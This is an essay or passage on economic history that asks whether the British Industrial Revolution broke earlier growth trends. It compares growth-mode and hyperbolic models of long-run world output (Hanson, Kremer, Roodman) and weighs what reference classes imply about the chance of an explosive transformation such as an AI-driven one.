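Some historians thought the revision went too far. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that national averages hid rapid change, and that Crafts and Harley had assumed slow growth in services and trades they could not measure. Peter Temin pointed out that Britain exported soap, pottery, stationery and many other goods. If only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have exported those and imported the rest. Crafts and Harley replied with a model in which a growing population and limited farmland could also explain the wide range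 of exports.

Later studies have supported the slower figures. Antràs and Voth's *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution* used wages, rents and other prices instead of quantities, and also found relatively slow productivity growth from 1770 to 1860. Crafts's survey *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021) again concluded that growth accelerated gradually, with no take-off.

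### When growth began

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted straight-line trends to the logarithm of output per person in the later version of the Broadberry series:

| Period | Trend growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in 70 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% | 2,300 years | 2% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 83 years | 80% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 257 years | 21% |
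| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 68 years | 105% |

The first acceleration therefore came about a century before the first cotton mills. It lasted only 44 years, during which the population hardly grew, and then growth slowed again. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye but also tried nearby dates. When they used a more flexible method without fixed breaks, the margins of error were so wide that no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant. Harvests and wars made output fluctuate from year to year, so small changes in the trend are hard to date.

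Changes in occupations also suggest that industrialisation started early. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) cites University of Cambridge research which found that the main shift of workers from farming to manufacturing in England and Wales took place between 1600 and 1700.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for the period. When plague cut the population, each surviving worker had more land to work and earned more. Wages fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity, the output people get from a given amount of land, labour and equipment, had probably not improved. After that, wages rose even though the population was larger. In its simplest form, the calculation is

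log productivity = log wage + *α* × log population + a constant

The team used the effects of the Black Death to estimate *α*, which measures how much a larger population lowers wages. If *α* were 0.5, for example, and the population doubled without any fall in wages, productivity would have had to rise by about 41 percent (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41).

The team found no productivity growth before 1600. Growth then averaged about 2 percent per decade until 1800, and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. Productivity would take about 350 years to double at the earlier rate and 140 years at the later one.

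The size of the acceleration depends heavily on how the model treats land. In 2021 Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of an earlier version, in which growth was 4 percent per decade until 1810 and then accelerated rapidly. Bouscasse and colleagues now let land become less important as coal replaced firewood and animal power, which both need a lot of land. This explains much of the extra output without a large jump in productivity. But the switch to coal was one of the main changes of the Industrial Revolution, so a small jump in measured productivity does not mean that little happened.

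### Cotton, coal and steam

Individual industries could grow far faster than the economy. British imports of raw cotton had taken about seventy years to rise from 2 million pounds a year to 4.8 million in the early 1770s. By 1800 they had reached 56 million, according to the older history *The Industrial Revolution*. Over about 27 years, the average growth rate was

(56 / 4.8)^(1/27) − 1 ≈ 9.5 percent a year

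At that rate imports doubled in less than eight years. Cotton clearly passes the trend test and the lifetime test.

Spinning machines made this possible. A hand wheel for cotton had one spindle and made one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented in the mid-1760s, turned many spindles at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame followed within a few years, and Samuel Crompton's mule in about 1779. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates made at the time, which give jennies 82 percent of all machine spindles in 1784 and 3 percent in 1811, when mules had 90 percent. A spinner could have learned the trade on a wheel, changed to a jenny and lived to see the jenny become obsolete.

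The early counts of spinning machines are rough. Arkwright guessed at the number of jennies, many of which were in people's homes, and Crompton may have undercounted rival machines because he wanted Parliament to reward him for the mule. Maw and colleagues studied 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery and concluded that the switch from hand to machine had raised productivity less than historians thought. The larger gains came over the following decades, as makers built bigger and faster machines that needed fewer workers.

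| Measure | Period | Multiplied by about | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British output per person | 1760–1830 | 1.3 | 213 years |
| Total British output | 1760–1830 | 2.6 | 50 years |
| Energy from coal, England and Wales | 1750–1850 | 12 | 28 years |
| Iron output | 1770–1815 | 4.5 | 21 years |
| Population of Manchester | 1760–1830 | 11 | 21 years |
| Machine spindles for cotton | 1784–1845 | 50 | 11 years |
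| Raw cotton imports | early 1770s–1800 | 12 | 8 years |

Coal use began to grow earlier than cotton production. Figures reproduced by Bouscasse and colleagues show that the energy England and Wales got from coal grew twelvefold between 1560 and 1700. By 1700, coal already supplied half of all energy. Growth slowed in the early eighteenth century and then sped up, until the amount doubled about every 24 years between 1800 and 1850. By 1850, coal supplied 92 percent of energy.

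Steam power, the usual symbol of the Industrial Revolution, was slow to affect the economy. Crafts estimates that it added only 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, which would have raised output by about 1 percent over those seventy years. Most of the gains from steam came after 1830, when engines became more efficient and railways spread. National output in 1830, sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine, therefore gave little sign of how much steam would later contribute.

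### What contemporaries expected

The economic historian E. A. Wrigley writes in VoxEU that the leading economists of the time, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth. He considers the defining feature of the Industrial Revolution to be growth fast enough to double output every 50 years or less. According to figures from Broadberry and colleagues, total output was already growing that fast from about 1780, before Malthus and Ricardo published their main works.

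The economists had a good reason for their view. In what Wrigley (2003) calls an "organic" economy, nearly everything people make comes from plants or animals, so the productivity of the land limits output. A growing population has to farm worse land or work the existing land harder, and each extra worker adds less than the last. Growth should therefore slow and eventually stop.

History seemed to support the economists too. Holland was the richest part of Europe in the early seventeenth century, but the estimates collected by Broadberry and colleagues put its output per person about a tenth lower in 1800 than in 1600. According to Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, Wrigley argues that the economists described exactly what had happened in earlier periods of industrial advance. They took an outside view, which failed because coal had begun to free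 the economy from the limits of the land.

Historians disagree about how soon these economists expected growth to end, and some think the end was too distant to count as a forecast. But in 1848, when British output was growing faster than ever, John Stuart Mill still discussed an eventual end to growth. People saw changes in particular industries much more clearly. By the 1830s, writers on the cotton trade were pointing out that its machines had come into use within living memory and comparing them to the printing press. So the Industrial Revolution largely fails the foresight test, since well-informed people saw new machines but did not expect them to bring lasting growth.

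### A break or a long acceleration?

Whether industry passes the trend test depends on which trend one extends. After 1822, output per person grew fast enough to double in seventy years. At the rate before 1663, it would have grown by about 2 percent in that time, so the break from that trend is clear. At the eighteenth-century rate, it would have grown by 21 percent, so the change from that trend is much smaller but still large.

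The Industrial Revolution may not look like a break from the earlier trend if that trend was itself one of acceleration. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) is a short note by a research group that gathers evidence about the future of AI. The group had not investigated the question properly and took no position, but it did make one "very crude" plot of the size of the world economy against its doubling time, with both on logarithmic scales. The Industrial Revolution was almost exactly on trend. The world economy had tended to grow faster as it got larger, and growth sped up about as much as one would expect from its size at the time.

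This result is not much comfort to a sceptic. If the Industrial Revolution broke the trend, new technology can apparently change the growth of the whole world economy, as AI Impacts points out. If it was on trend, the trend was one of ever faster growth, and anyone who expected the future to resemble the recent past would have been wrong anyway. (Whether such a trend still holds depends on the models that economists fit to world product.)

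Output per person also understates the break because it leaves out how many people the economy could support. England's population roughly doubled between 1450 and 1600, and real wages fell substantially. In the first half of the nineteenth century the population nearly doubled while wages rose, which had never happened before in England.

Those who think industrialisation was too drawn out to be a single event have a strong case about its beginning. Productivity started to grow in the seventeenth century, workers had moved out of farming long before the factories, and nobody could point to a year or even a decade in which Britain as a whole changed. This early period also fails the lifetime test, since someone who lived from 1760 to 1830 would have seen output per person rise by only about a quarter.

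Industrialisation began slowly, but it later brought large changes within a single lifetime. Someone who lived from 1830 to 1900 saw output per person roughly double, and also had railways, the telegraph and cheap factory cloth. Manchester changed earlier, growing from a town of 17,000 people in 1760 to a city of 180,000 by 1830. Judged by ordinary people's lives, the Industrial Revolution took two or three lifetimes in Britain. That is too slow to resemble a singularity, but a forecast that life would stay familiar would still have been badly wrong.

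### Countries that industrialised later

Countries that industrialised after Britain often did so much faster. The figures for the other countries below are rounded:

| Country | Period | Yearly growth of output per person | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1830–1870 | 1.2% | 57 years |
| Japan | 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 8% | 9 years |
| South Korea | 1961–1996 | 7% | 10 years |
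| China (official figures) | 1978–2018 | 8% | 9 years |

In its first decades of industry, Japan's economy grew only slightly faster than Britain's had. Its fastest growth came after the Second World War, when output per person rose almost sixfold in 23 years. South Korea's output per person rose about tenfold in 35 years, and the share of its workers in farming fell from more than 60 percent in the early 1960s to about 12 percent in the mid-1990s. Many economists think China's official growth figures are too high, but even at 6 percent a year, its output per person would have grown about tenfold in forty years.

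These changes happened well within a lifetime. A South Korean born on a farm in 1950 could have worked in a car factory at 30 and used the internet at 50. The changes also broke with each country's own trend, although someone who had studied Britain or Japan could have foreseen the kind of change, though not its date.

Part of the speed came from copying. South Korean firms could buy machines and learn methods that other countries had taken two centuries to develop, just as the first farmers in Britain arrived with crops and livestock that others had domesticated. Postwar Europe had similar advantages. Crafts reports that output per hour grew by 5.8 percent a year in West Germany between 1950 and 1973, helped by reconstruction, workers leaving farms and the chance to catch up with the United States. A country that already has the best technology can't grow this way, so these cases don't show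 that the whole world could grow at 8 percent a year.

Economic records show how fast people can adapt. South Koreans moved from farms to factories and offices in about a generation and a half, though they presumably had the same basic dispositions as the British, who industrialised more slowly. This weakens the sceptic's strongest argument, that human dispositions might limit how quickly a society takes up new machines. Britain was probably slow more because the machines had to be invented and improved than because of any fixed limit on how quickly people could get used to them.

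## Models fitted to the long record of growth

World product grew faster under farming than under foraging, and faster still after the Industrial Revolution. Growth may have sped up in two jumps, with fairly steady rates before and after each, or it may have sped up continuously. Researchers have fitted both kinds of model to estimates of world product that go back thousands or even millions of years, and both kinds can predict explosive economic growth this century.

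### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BC, so researchers multiply a guess at population by a guess at income per person. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman assumes that people in 10,000 BC each produced $400 a year in 1990 prices, roughly enough to survive on. For a population of 4 million, that gives a world product of $1.6 billion.

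The population figures come mostly from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They used ancient censuses, such as those of Rome and China, and otherwise relied on judgement. Roodman's plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, quotes their defence: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other compilers' figures rarely differ from theirs by more than 30 percent, but the compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. A database that climate researchers use gives margins of error of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

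Estimates of early incomes are no more reliable. The economic historian Brad De Long noticed that from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, higher incomes went with faster population growth. In 1998 he applied this relationship to prehistoric population growth to estimate incomes as far back as a million years ago. Roodman doubts that a pattern from the years when people were escaping subsistence also held while they were still living at that level. By De Long's method, income per person rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, whereas in the economic historian Angus Maddison's later estimates it fell from $467 to $453. Roodman's own series has a similar weakness. To fill gaps, he assumes that income moved with population, so his figure for world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although survivors of the Black Death in Europe probably earned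 more.

A curve fitted to such figures may therefore partly recover the assumptions that went into them.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) treats history as a few growth modes, long periods in which world product grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. In the May 2000 version, he took De Long's series and replaced its oldest population figures with about ten thousand people 2 million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points.

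Hanson first tried adding exponential terms together. A fast-growing term can start out tiny and still overtake the others. Four terms fitted the data well, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. He therefore tried a formula that lets a transition be sudden or gradual:

C = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the output of the old mode, *y* is that of the new one, and C is the total. If *a* = 1, the formula simply adds them. If *a* is very large, C is just the larger of the two, and the economy switches abruptly when *y* overtakes *x*. If *a* is close to zero, the growth rate drifts slowly from the old rate to the new one. With this formula, three modes were enough:

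| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | *a* for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth, which sounds odd, because farming took over much more slowly in calendar years. The formula shows what he means. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the time in which the new mode's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent is

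ln 81 / (*a* × difference between the two growth rates)

This comes to about 2,400 years for farming and 430 for industry. But 2,400 years is about 1 percent of the time the hunting economy took to double, while 430 years is nearly half of the farming economy's doubling time. Hanson suggests that farming displaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools.

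The date of 2020 for industry is stranger, because it implies that the industrial transition is only half finished and that the world economy will eventually double every 6.3 years, which it has never done for long. Hanson looked for something that was growing at an industrial pace before the whole economy was, and proposed science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. He thought this evidence was weak, but it illustrates how a new mode of growth could expand quickly for generations while it was too small to affect the total.

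The hunting mode has the weakest support. Roodman checked the figure of half a million people and found what looks like an arithmetic error. Kenneth Weiss, who produced the figure, assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre on 34.5 million square kilometres, which makes 9.7 million people. When Roodman asked him about it, Weiss readily assumed there was an error. A population of 9.7 million would be more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, hundreds of thousands of years later, so the hunting era would no longer look like steady growth.

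Hanson has also changed his description of the farming transition. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says the transition in his model is about as smooth as the industrial one, with growth accelerating from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. He cites the archaeological case against a sudden human revolution as support, but evidence that people made sophisticated tools early does not measure how fast their economy grew.

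### A doubling every two weeks

Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. To get a third example, he added the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before there were any human economies. If the next mode speeds up growth by the same factor as a past one, its doubling time is 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, divided by that factor:

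| Past transition | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 34 million / 224,000 ≈ 152 | 2.2 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 224,000 / 909 ≈ 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 / 6.3 ≈ 144 | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson gives 2.1 weeks for the first row, presumably because of rounding. At a doubling every 2.3 weeks, an economy would grow about six-million-fold in a year. Hanson admitted that this was fantastic but argued that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have seemed fantastic too.

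He called the estimate "remarkably precise", but the precision comes from the choice of formula. Hanson's sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. Applying that model's past speed-ups to its current doubling time of 15 years gives a next doubling time of anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson's earlier announcement in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave a similarly wide range of one month to four years.

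A decade later, Hanson restated the argument in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that past transitions had sped up growth by 60 to 250 times, so an economy that doubled every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has not yet reached.

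Even on Hanson's assumptions, the timing is much less certain than the speed. If world product grew as much in the industrial mode as it had under hunting or farming, the next mode should have appeared in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got 2072 when he used brains as the guide, and dates from 2067 to 2120 when he counted the doublings differently.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what happened by 2000. The sum of four exponentials implied that world product would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode formula, which he preferred, implied only 22-fold growth because it put the takeover by industry around 2060 instead of 2020, but it gave nearly the same final doubling time, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that growth rates are easier to predict than dates. The test was somewhat generous to the models, since he already knew how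 the twentieth century had gone when he chose the number of terms.

Growth since 2000 is a fairer test of Hanson's three-mode formula. His published parameters imply that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and a 15-year doubling time implies about 2.4-fold. According to Open Philanthropy's account, it doubled. Different ways of measuring output may explain part of the gap, but growth has not moved towards the faster rate the formula predicts.

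Hanson revised the paper substantially in October 2000, and the later wording is more cautious. In May he wrote that the world economy "will likely see a very dramatic change" within a century. The later text says "could see", according to *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy. The abstract of Hanson's later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, but puts its doubling time at days instead of weeks. Hanson kept the three modes and the contrast between a sharp farming transition and a smooth industrial one.

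### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The rival approach models growth as hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with size, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The most famous example is a 1960 article in *Science* in which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot projected that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

As Roodman explains, they started from a peculiarity of exponential growth. If two villages each grow by 1 percent a year, the two together also grow by 1 percent, as if the villagers had nothing to do with one another. Real people compete for land and copy one another's inventions, so the size of the whole population should affect how fast it grows. In Roodman's notation, their equation is

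d*y*/d*t* = *s* × *y*^(1 + *B*)

where *y* is population and *s* is a constant. The growth rate is then *s* × *y*^*B*. If *B* = 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger population grows faster, and the population becomes infinite at some date *T*. At any time *t* before then,

growth rate = 1 / (*B* × (*T* − *t*))

For world population, the fitted value of *B* was close to 1. When *B* is 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it doubles between 1,000 and 500 years before the end, and again between 500 and 250.

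The curve matched two thousand years of population estimates, but its predictions began to fail almost at once. It implied population growth of about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 and about 4 percent in 2001. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Von Foerster and his colleagues meant the exact date as a joke, and nobody expected an infinite population. But the general prediction that the population would grow ever faster also failed. Nothing in the model's good fit to two thousand years of estimates indicated that the pattern would end within a decade.

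### Kremer's loop from people to ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the hyperbolic pattern, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. In its simplest form, the explanation has three steps.

Output depends on technology, *A*, and population, *P*, on a fixed amount of land:

output = *A* × *P*^*α*

The exponent *α* is less than 1, because each extra farmer has less land to work. If people have more children whenever they can feed them, population grows until output per person falls back to the subsistence level, *m*. Setting *A* × *P*^(*α* − 1) equal to *m* gives

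*P* = (*A* / *m*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

Finally, suppose that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use it. A plough serves one farmer at a time, but any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, *g* × *P*, and so

growth rate of population = *g* × *P* / (1 − *α*)

This is von Foerster's equation with *B* = 1. More people have more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. If *α* is one half, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 2 percent more people. A population that is twice as large grows at twice the rate.

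Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back a million years. Using the figures up to 1960, he estimated *B* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. The equation treats a Stone Age hunter and a modern engineer as equally good sources of growth, apart from the technology they inherit. It also depends on people turning extra output into extra children, which they have largely stopped doing.

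### Roodman's random histories

Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error. Roodman objected that a shock has lasting effects. A plague that kills inventors slows later growth too, and an invention that arrives a thousand years early brings others forward. He therefore added chance to the equation itself. Roughly, in each short interval,

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + a random shock

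Here *y* is world product instead of population, and *δ* covers steady losses, such as machines wearing out or people forgetting skills. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from figures for world product since 10,000 BC. At that value each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before, so growth accelerates less steeply than in Kremer's model, but world product still reaches infinity in a finite time.

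Simulations with the fitted equation produced very different histories from the same start. In one of the first twenty, output exploded to infinity before 3000 BC, and in some it had not done so by AD 5000. When the simulations started in 10,000 BC, the median date of the explosion was 1527. When Roodman started them from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent range of plus or minus 16 years. The probability that output would never explode was about 1 in 10^69.

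That tiny number is the probability if the equation is right, and the chance that the equation is wrong is much larger. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and might either grow enormously or collapse. When his model included natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed.

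He also used the equation to check whether the Industrial Revolution was a break. He fitted it to data up to 1700, ran it forward many times, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the runs. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the equation now included the earlier burst of growth. Output therefore grew faster in the nineteenth century than ordinary acceleration and ordinary luck would explain, which is some evidence for a break. Since 1990, four consecutive data points have been low because growth has been slower and steadier than the equation predicts.

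Roodman's case for taking hyperbolic growth seriously also rests on economic theory. Suppose an economy makes 1 unit of output from 1 unit each of workers, equipment, skills and technology, and invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The growth rate keeps rising because the economy invests in technology as well as in everything else.

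The standard growth model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s avoids this by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman concludes that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. But the best records show steady growth. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration, even as the country became vastly richer and spent far more on research. A theory that can't easily account for two centuries of good data may be incomplete.

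### The break around 1960

In *1960*, a post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander drew on ideas from the AI researcher Paul Christiano to argue that the loop was real but later broke. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different dates. Until the mid-twentieth century, the doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. They stopped falling around 1960.

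Alexander's explanation is that people began to have fewer children than they could afford, so more output no longer led to more people and therefore more inventors. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but, as he put it, "tractors can't invent things". He called the argument very speculative, and added that AI could restart the loop between output and inventors if money could buy more researchers.

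On this view, total output stayed on its old growth path through the Industrial Revolution, but the gains began to raise incomes. Until then, output had grown slowly enough for population to catch up. Once it grew faster than population could, the surplus went into higher incomes. This fits AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which found in De Long's data that growth tended to be faster when the economy was larger. Hanson fitted his separate growth modes to largely the same data.

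The date of the break is less clear than Alexander's title suggests. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts the change in family size around 1880 and says growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. The difference may be mostly geographical, since Alexander also thinks Britain left the hyperbolic path around 1900 and the world as a whole left it later.

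Alexander goes too far when he says that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have predicted infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. When Roodman ran his model from 10,000 BC, chance alone moved the date of the explosion by thousands of years. The line in Alexander's graph also looks straighter than the evidence justifies, because the graph measures time backwards from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which squeezes the poorly known millennia of farming into a small space.

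### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked whether the ancient evidence shows growth accelerating at all. He found most of the data too unreliable to tell. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also examined archaeological data new to economists and judged the best of them "at least weakly in tension" with steady acceleration. He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that this could just as well have been a single transition.

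A simple calculation shows how little the ancient figures can bear. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500, and compare two estimates for AD 1:

| Population in AD 1 | Average growth before AD 1 | Average growth from AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% a year | 0.061% a year |
| 255 million | 0.042% a year | 0.034% a year |

Growth accelerated by more than half under the lower estimate but slowed under the higher one. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, which is within the 75 percent margin of error for that date.

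Garfinkel also had two objections to Kremer's theory. With newer data for one of its key parameters, the theory might no longer predict hyperbolic growth. And innovation probably explains less of early growth than Kremer assumed, since farmers could also raise output by clearing more land or adopting crops from elsewhere.

In a reply to the post, Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 were too noisy to show acceleration. He thought this removed one piece of evidence but otherwise left the case much the same. Three separate exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. They also fit badly after 1500, when the data improve and growth clearly sped up over several centuries. Christiano suspected that people believe in separate revolutions mainly because historians tell the story that way. He also distrusted the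 archaeological data, because when people change how they live, they also change how much they leave behind for archaeologists to date.

Christiano's point about simplicity is a strong objection to a forecast of exactly three modes. It is a weaker objection to Garfinkel, who needs only one transition and accepts that growth before it followed no neat pattern. Another commenter replied that the stories of specific causes, such as the domestication of plants, were more concrete than that of continuous improvement.

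Roodman answered that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer's theory says, even though any value above zero eventually leads to an explosion. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question. Roodman agreed that growth might have accelerated in episodes, as his own results for the nineteenth century suggested, and that the episodes might all be in the past. But he did not think this made an explosion much less likely, since Hanson had also assumed that growth accelerated in episodes and still predicted an explosion.

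In Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to steady acceleration, and said he was far from confident in it. If better data refuted it, he would turn to growth modes, which also suggest a good chance of explosive growth this century, though his case would be somewhat weaker. He conceded that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Without that regularity, Hanson's growth-mode model shows that another jump is possible but can't predict its date or speed. Karnofsky was defending his own earlier argument, and his foundation had published Roodman's work.

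### What the models imply about sudden change

The models disagree about which past changes were breaks and about what would count as normal in future:

| Model | Breaks in the growth of world product | If the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| Growth modes | Farming and industry | Steady growth, then another jump |
| Hyperbolic growth | None | Ever faster growth, with an explosion around mid-century |
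| Hyperbolic growth until about 1960 | The end of acceleration | Steady or slowing growth, unless something restarts the loop |
| A single industrial transition | Industry | No clear forecast |

A hyperbolic explosion would fail the trend test because it would continue the earlier trend, but it could still transform a person's life. On a smooth curve with Roodman's *B* of 0.55 and world product reaching infinity in 2047, the first seventy-year lifetime in which world product doubles starts in about 1826. Growth is about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and reaches 30 percent a year around 2040. Someone born in 2000 would see both rates by the age of forty, though the curve would never change direction.

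A new growth mode would be a break by any test. Hanson worked out an example in which growth first rises noticeably in 2041. In 2040, the growth rate is less than half a percent above normal (3 percent growth becomes at most 3.02 percent), which no statistician could detect. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Anyone watching world product would get almost no warning, but someone watching the right industry might see it doubling very fast while it was still small.

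Models in which acceleration ends in the twentieth century give sceptics some support, because they explain why growth has been steady for decades and might stay so. But their explanation depends on how many people are having ideas and how those people use their wealth, and they do not cover whether human dispositions change.

### Why so few transitions cannot settle it

The models differ most about the long farming era. The table shows how many years world product would take to double at the growth rate of each date, according to Hanson's three-mode formula and to the smooth hyperbola:

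| Date | Growth modes | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC | 940 | 1,920 |
| AD 1 | 909 | 780 |
| 1000 | 905 | 400 |
| 1500 | 540 | 210 |
| 1820 | 53 | 87 |
| 1950 | 19 | 37 |
| 2019 | 13 | 11 |

Between 3000 BC and AD 1000, growth hardly changes in Hanson's version and becomes almost five times as fast in the other. Good data for those four thousand years could show which version fits better, but researchers have mostly guesses for that period. The two versions give nearly the same growth rate for 2019, and both rates are too high, since the latest doubling took 19 years.

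Fit alone cannot show whether growth came in a series of exponential steps or followed a single hyperbola. Hanson's three-mode formula had an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for his best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the formula has eight adjustable numbers (three starting sizes, three growth rates and two values of *a*), and the simple hyperbola has only three. With enough steps, a series of exponentials can approximate almost any accelerating curve. Random shocks can also make steady acceleration look like a series of steps.

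Other shapes are possible too. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that productivity rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If it starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, it grows by 1 percent in the first year but by only 0.5 percent a year once it reaches 200. For the more distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. So the same history might contain three jumps since the Middle Ages, with the growth rate slowly declining after each.

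Two or three transitions are also too few to show how large the next would be. Suppose the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve. If farming and industry are the only examples, a standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next change runs from roughly half the current growth rate to nearly 70,000 times that rate. Adding the growth of animal brains as a third example narrows the range to a speed-up of between 40 and 760 times, or a doubling time of three days to eight weeks. Much of the apparent precision of Hanson's forecast therefore comes from treating the growth of animal brains over hundreds of millions of years as the same kind of event as the spread of farming and industry.

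## What base rate follows from the past

Farming and industry are too few cases to show how large or fast the next transformation would be, but they might still show roughly how often transformations happen. Estimates from this history put the chance of one in a lifetime anywhere from zero to about 30 percent, depending mostly on what people count and what they divide it by.

### A class with no successes

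In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw argued that nobody needed to study the case for a singularity in detail. taw grouped belief in a singularity with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and put the success rate of that class at 0 percent. taw invited readers to find a convincing class in which a singularity was probable.

Readers offered several reference classes. One suggested things that experts had once called impossible, such as flying machines. Another put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and said that class also had a success rate of zero. Others replied that a new world did arrive with the Industrial Revolution.

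taw's class consists of predictions, so its record measures how reliable prophets are. It doesn't measure how often the world changes. The leading economists of industrialising Britain did not expect lasting growth, so industry would hardly appear on a list of fulfilled prophecies, but it happened anyway. The failures do show that an announcement of a new world is weak evidence that one is coming. Someone who hears another should stay close to whatever estimate they had before.

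A different commenter defended the outside view by pointing to the historical record. In the 1890s people feared that coal would run out, and in the 1960s that food would. Anyone who ignored the details and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted that the economy would keep growing at 2 or 3 percent a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, answered with a list of unprecedented events, including powered flight, nuclear weapons and the end of the Cold War. The commenter replied that none of them had changed the long-term trends, since flight had not raised the growth rate and the end of the Cold War had not brought world peace.

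This is a better argument than taw's, and on economic growth it is largely right. Its weakness is that it counts only from 1800, after growth had accelerated, so its reference class can't include the acceleration. Someone who used the same method in 1800, with twenty-year periods since 1600, would have badly underestimated growth over the next century. The commenter granted that the Industrial Revolution might be a better counterexample, but added that it was hardly one event.

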